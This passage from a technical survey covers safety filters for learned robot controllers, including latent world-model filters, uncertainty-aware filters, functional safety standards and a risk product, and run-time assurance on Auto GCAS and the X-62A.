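A world model's encoder learns to keep the information that helps it predict, which may not include what matters for safety. If it maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state z, any filter that uses only z must treat them alike, so it must either accept the unsafe action or refuse the safe one.

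Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data.

They compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal and a block stood in a random place. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

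| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels too | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of goals without a filter, but 48% of those runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. The first encoder had left the block almost completely out of its representation, even though the block was plainly visible in the images. The filter using that encoder still met the 2% target because the target is an average and most unsafe actions involved the walls.

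The calibration also used recorded random actions, which differ from those a planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues leave hardware tests and the extension to planned actions to future work.

### Plans that are safe in the model

A planner can also use the world model to search for a good sequence of actions, with safety as a constraint on the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) does this using only recorded data. A network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the barrier h is this distance minus a buffer. At each planned step, h may shrink by at most 5%.

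The planner replaces the learned dynamics, rewards and barrier with linear approximations around its current plan and solves the resulting convex problem. It then simulates the new plan in the full model, keeps it if it is better, and repeats this up to 40 times. Because this search finds only nearby improvements, the planner starts from a plan found by random sampling.

Younger tested the planner on two simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The inputs were laser-style distance readings and body sensors, not images. In the main comparison, 21% of the planner's 240 episodes ended in a violation, against 25% for each of two sampling planners with the same computing time. This difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger included all six models trained for this planning horizon. Without the sampled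 starting plan, the new planner's violation rate was 58%. It collected more reward than the sampling planners when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead, but planning even ten steps took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds.

When the search converges, the planner can certify that its plan satisfies the barrier condition and that no small change would improve it. Younger states that this enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. The certificate would hold on the real robot only with a margin for prediction errors. If the real next latent state differs from the prediction by up to e, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, one step needs a margin of Le. In most of Younger's tests, the model could multiply an existing error by up to 1.5 at each step. The worst-case error after ten steps is then 113e, which would require an impractically large margin.

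Mootz and colleagues describe a second margin, for real states that share a latent state but differ in safety. They note that calculating either margin requires the true state. Errors measured on recorded actions may also be misleadingly low. Younger points out that an optimiser tends to find actions for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards or complete safety.

The learned barrier was still a useful warning signal. A violation followed within the planning horizon on 0.04% of steps where the plan satisfied the barrier, compared with 3% of steps where it did not. The model had flagged the plan as unsafe before 93% to 98% of violations, but the planner had no backup controller to switch to.

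### Filters for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Designers can treat such a model as the nominal controller and filter its output without retraining it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. The paper also describes two earlier filters for these models, one that prevents collisions and one that enforces semantic constraints.

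A semantic constraint, such as a rule against carrying water over a laptop, depends on what the objects are. To enforce it with a barrier function, software has to recognise the cup and the laptop, infer that the combination is dangerous, and mark a region that the cup may not enter. The barrier proof covers only the movement around that region, so it does not protect a laptop that the software fails to recognise. A latent filter like the one by Nakamura and colleagues skips these steps but needs recordings of the failure.

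A safety filter that constrains only the gripper may let the robot's elbow hit someone. *VLPSA* (2026) therefore covers the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several links of the arm.

Filtering can also leave the robot in a position that its training demonstrations never included, so the model may be unable to continue the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on more diverse demonstrations.

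### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model still makes predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a certain dangerous area. When the car drove into that area in a simulated run, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

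Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree. It treats a predicted state as a failure if the disagreement u exceeds a threshold c:

ℓ_new = min{ℓ(z), κ(c − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The reachability computation then learns to steer away before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory. Conformal calibration sets c so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations. This guarantee limits false alarms but does not establish what share of unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch.

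Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder uncertainty measure, which does not separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the trials unfinished. In a hardware test, a Franka arm replayed 50 recordings in which a Jenga tower had collapsed, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

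### Widening the margin instead

Disagreement between the networks is a poor warning signal when they all make the same mistake. In a simulation from *When World Models Lie*, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle even though it was using UNISafe.

The alternative filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference uses recent errors to set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest V within q of its next prediction. In the slippery patch, the errors rose immediately, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

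On a simulated arm with deliberate model errors, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate, though it also left some runs unfinished because the nominal controller had never learned to continue after an intervention.

In 480 hardware runs, a Franka arm replayed recordings of throwing a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. But a replay follows a fixed recording regardless of what happens, so this test could not show the stalling seen in simulation.

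Measured error is also an incomplete signal. It appears only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late to prevent a fast failure. Mootz and colleagues point out that an error monitor uses the same latent state as the filter, so it cannot detect an obstacle that the encoder has left out.

### The cost of false alarms

In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the cost of false alarms depended on both the permitted miss rate and the encoder:

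| Unsafe actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, world model's encoder | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

About 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe in normal use and the refusal rates for safe and unsafe actions stayed the same, 94% of refusals would be false alarms, even with the separate encoder and a 2% miss rate. Stopping at every alarm would then waste much of the robot's time.

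Wider margins also have a limit. On Younger's easier task, increasing the buffer from zero to 0.5 m cut the violation rate from 57% to 7%, but the robot collected less reward than with a 0.1 m buffer. On the more crowded task, the rate fell from 37% to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the planner often found no plan that kept the required distance. When the planner finds no such plan, the robot needs a fallback. An arm that can safely hold still loses only time by stopping, but a drone or a car in traffic needs a backup manoeuvre that does not rely on the images or predictions now in doubt.

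## How certificates enter a safety case

Before a learned controller may carry passengers, someone has to justify every assumption in the proof, including the backup manoeuvre. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A theorem about a safe set can be one step in that argument. Engineers must also show that the designers listed the right failures, that the model and disturbance set describe the physical machine, that the sensors deliver the state the theorem refers to, and that the software computes what the theorem describes.

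### Functional safety and the risk product

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Its vocabulary comes mainly from two standards, IEC 61508, which covers many industries, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The standards require developers to demonstrate that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level, which need not be zero.

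Hess and colleagues express this as a product that has to stay below an acceptance criterion:

risk = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

- R is the rate of hazardous behaviour.
- P_E is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event.
- P_C is the probability that nobody and nothing can control that event.
- P_S is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery van's learned controller fails to slow for an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. In a tenth of these cases, the obstacle is close enough to matter. A remote supervisor or another road user prevents a collision in 80% of those, and half of the collisions that still happen cause severe injury. The acceptance criterion is 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour.

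| Factor | No filter | Filter, obstacles always detected | Filter, one critical event in ten starts with an undetected obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (per hour) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| P_E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P_C | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| P_S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk (per hour) | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The filter lowers only P_C. The learned controller makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them get out of control. Hess and colleagues argue that in the ideal case P_C falls to zero, which makes the whole product zero however bad the controller is. In the last column, the filter cannot detect what the controller missed and nothing else catches the error, so the risk falls by only half and is still 50 times the criterion.

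A filter can also add a hazard. For example, it could trigger an emergency stop on a motorway for no reason, so the hazard analysis needs a separate entry for unnecessary stops.

### What the standards ask of learned components

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A learned controller can cause an accident even when nothing is broken, for example because its training data contained few cyclists at dusk. ISO 21448 covers such cases ("safety of the intended functionality"). Developers search for conditions that trigger unwanted behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and repeat. Hess and colleagues point out that this process cannot ensure developers find every relevant scenario. They also cite estimates that road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, for the statistical reasons discussed earlier.

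A proof can assume that the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, for example on a dry road, but these standards also require the vehicle to detect when it is approaching or leaving that domain and start a fallback. The fallback is usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition".

Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles and requires logic that supervises the AI component and keeps its behaviour within predefined limits. This logic may include a non-AI backup function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report for all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

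For the second of these uses, Hess and colleagues describe an architecture based on the technical report. The learned component and a backup system each compute an output, a monitor checks predefined safety conditions, and a switch decides which output reaches the actuators. This layout resembles that of a switching safety filter. IEC 61508 also recommends formal methods, particularly where a safety function must be very reliable, which favours filters that come with a proof.

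However, a safety filter only partly matches the recommended monitor. The monitor should detect when conditions depart from those assumed during development, whereas the filter detects when the state approaches the edge of the safe set. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not directly detect changes in the data. In the earlier braking example, another component would have to detect that the road is wet.

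The guidance is still developing. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title as the report. Its first part is called "Requirements", and its third gives worked examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, these examples include conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

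### The survey's own assumption

Hess and colleagues assume that the control system knows exactly both its own state and the set of harmful states, so that they can isolate the effect of disturbances on the dynamics. But they define an open environment as one with objects and events that nobody anticipated during design. The argument that P_C can reach zero therefore relies on assumptions that exclude much of what makes an environment open.

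Hess and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a real filter can reduce P_C but not eliminate it, because of sensor noise, temporary occlusion and unknown disturbances. Designers must also define the domain and identify the hazards before the filter can enforce anything. Proving that the safe set is invariant may take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter supervises. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but do not say by how much, and a developer cannot yet use a proof to justify cutting a specific number of test miles.

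### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Military aviation has used a system of this kind for over a decade, with a human pilot as the nominal controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Some of these pilots are disoriented, and others have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

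*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a US defence study in 2005–06 found no change in the accident rate despite several generations of warning systems. Frequent false alarms led pilots to switch the warnings off, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. With a warning system, P_C in the risk product still depends on the pilot who has just lost control.

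Auto GCAS takes over instead:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with the nearby terrain, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the recovery model.
4. If the recovery is about to become impossible, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

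This works like the backup filters described earlier, with one fixed manoeuvre and obstacles mapped in advance. Unusually, the engineers based the safety margin on what pilots would accept. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The results showed that they would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. All the errors then had to fit within those 1.5 seconds, which is about 300 m of height for an aircraft descending at 200 m/s.

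For Auto GCAS, the users first set the maximum conservatism, and the engineers then had to make the map and the prediction accurate enough to stay within it. Most methods in the research literature instead start with the uncertainty and accept whatever conservatism follows. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the requirements in an order that reflects the users' priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, Auto GCAS does not offer a worst-case guarantee. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

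### Saves, false alarms and limits

The test programme that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. If the recoveries had been independent draws from the situations that arise in service, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.18% at 95% confidence. But test engineers choose their conditions, so the figure is only a rough guide.

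The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory later credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity and was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft righted itself.

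Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system, as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them. The F-16 total is more convincing because it includes pilots who were unconscious. Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and the laboratory's count reached 11 within about six years.

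Evidence on false alarms is thinner. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but Shapiro gives no figure for unnecessary recoveries in service. Such a figure would matter to a safety case because pilots can switch the system off, and a disabled filter does not lower P_C.

Lyons and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that pilots could fly closer to the ground than before by watching two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. The calculated benefit assumes that pilots fly as they always did. If they take more risks, R rises while P_C falls. The system also protects only against collisions with the ground, and its developers built a separate one for collisions with other aircraft.

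More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of carrier aircraft. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Learned controllers in flight

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for safety filters and similar monitors. Since December 2022, learned controllers have flown with such a monitor on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School.

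The Air Current reports that "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s protect the aircraft by monitoring more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

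DARPA, the military research agency, ran the programme. Its account of the first flights, republished in I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, mentions some differences from simulation but no major issues. The learned controllers later flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them 1.1 seconds apart if that was their closing speed.

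Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the flights are poor statistical evidence about any one controller. Even 21 accident-free flights with unchanged software would be compatible with an accident rate of 13% per flight at 95% confidence. But the flights illustrate a practical advantage of run-time assurance. The safety trips stayed the same, so the team did not have to prove each new controller safe before flying it.

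Later tests have extended the range of tasks. DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous interceptions in eight flights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that AI agents for evading missiles flew more than 100 test points, and that engineers corrected the agents' code and reloaded it within hours. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that other F-16s with a new autonomy kit have begun flying with a human supervising the AI.

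The safety pilot was the last line of defence in the X-62A's safety system, so the system's record applies to the trips and the pilot together. To separate their contributions, an assessor would need to know how often the trips fired and how often the pilot intervened without a trip.

### Can a small monitor carry the safety case?

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that a verified monitor makes an unverified learned controller acceptable. The monitor's guarantee holds whatever the controller proposes, so developers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. The monitor is also usually much simpler than the controller, and a single proof can cover a class of situations too large to test one by one.

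Critics reply that the monitor inherits errors in perception and in the stated domain. A proof about avoiding obstacles covers only the obstacles the monitor detects. If the monitor and the controller both rely on the same neural network to find pedestrians, neither will respond to a pedestrian it misses. Hsu and colleagues, who make a strong case for filters, also call perfect knowledge of the state a simplification and name sensor noise and occlusion as important exceptions. Defining the domain too narrowly also limits the guarantee, because the machine will leave the domain more often.

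The aviation cases support the first argument, but under favourable conditions. Auto GCAS takes its data from a navigation system and a stored map, not from the pilot it supervises. The ground does not move, and a fixed manoeuvre leads away from it. The X-62A has known limits and a safety pilot. A driverless car must detect moving people with its own sensors, and nobody on board can take over.

Designers can give the car's monitor a separate sensor, such as a radar that triggers braking for any large object ahead. This reduces errors that defeat both systems, but a simple detector is likely to trigger braking for harmless objects too. Experience with aircraft ground warnings shows how users respond to frequent false alarms.

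The supporters have the better argument for hazards that a monitor can measure independently and a known manoeuvre can escape, but the critics have the better one for a car among pedestrians, because its safety case depends mainly on the evidence about perception. In the last column of the invented example, a perfect filter would lower the risk by only about 1%, while halving the share of critical events that begin with an undetected obstacle would cut the risk almost in half.
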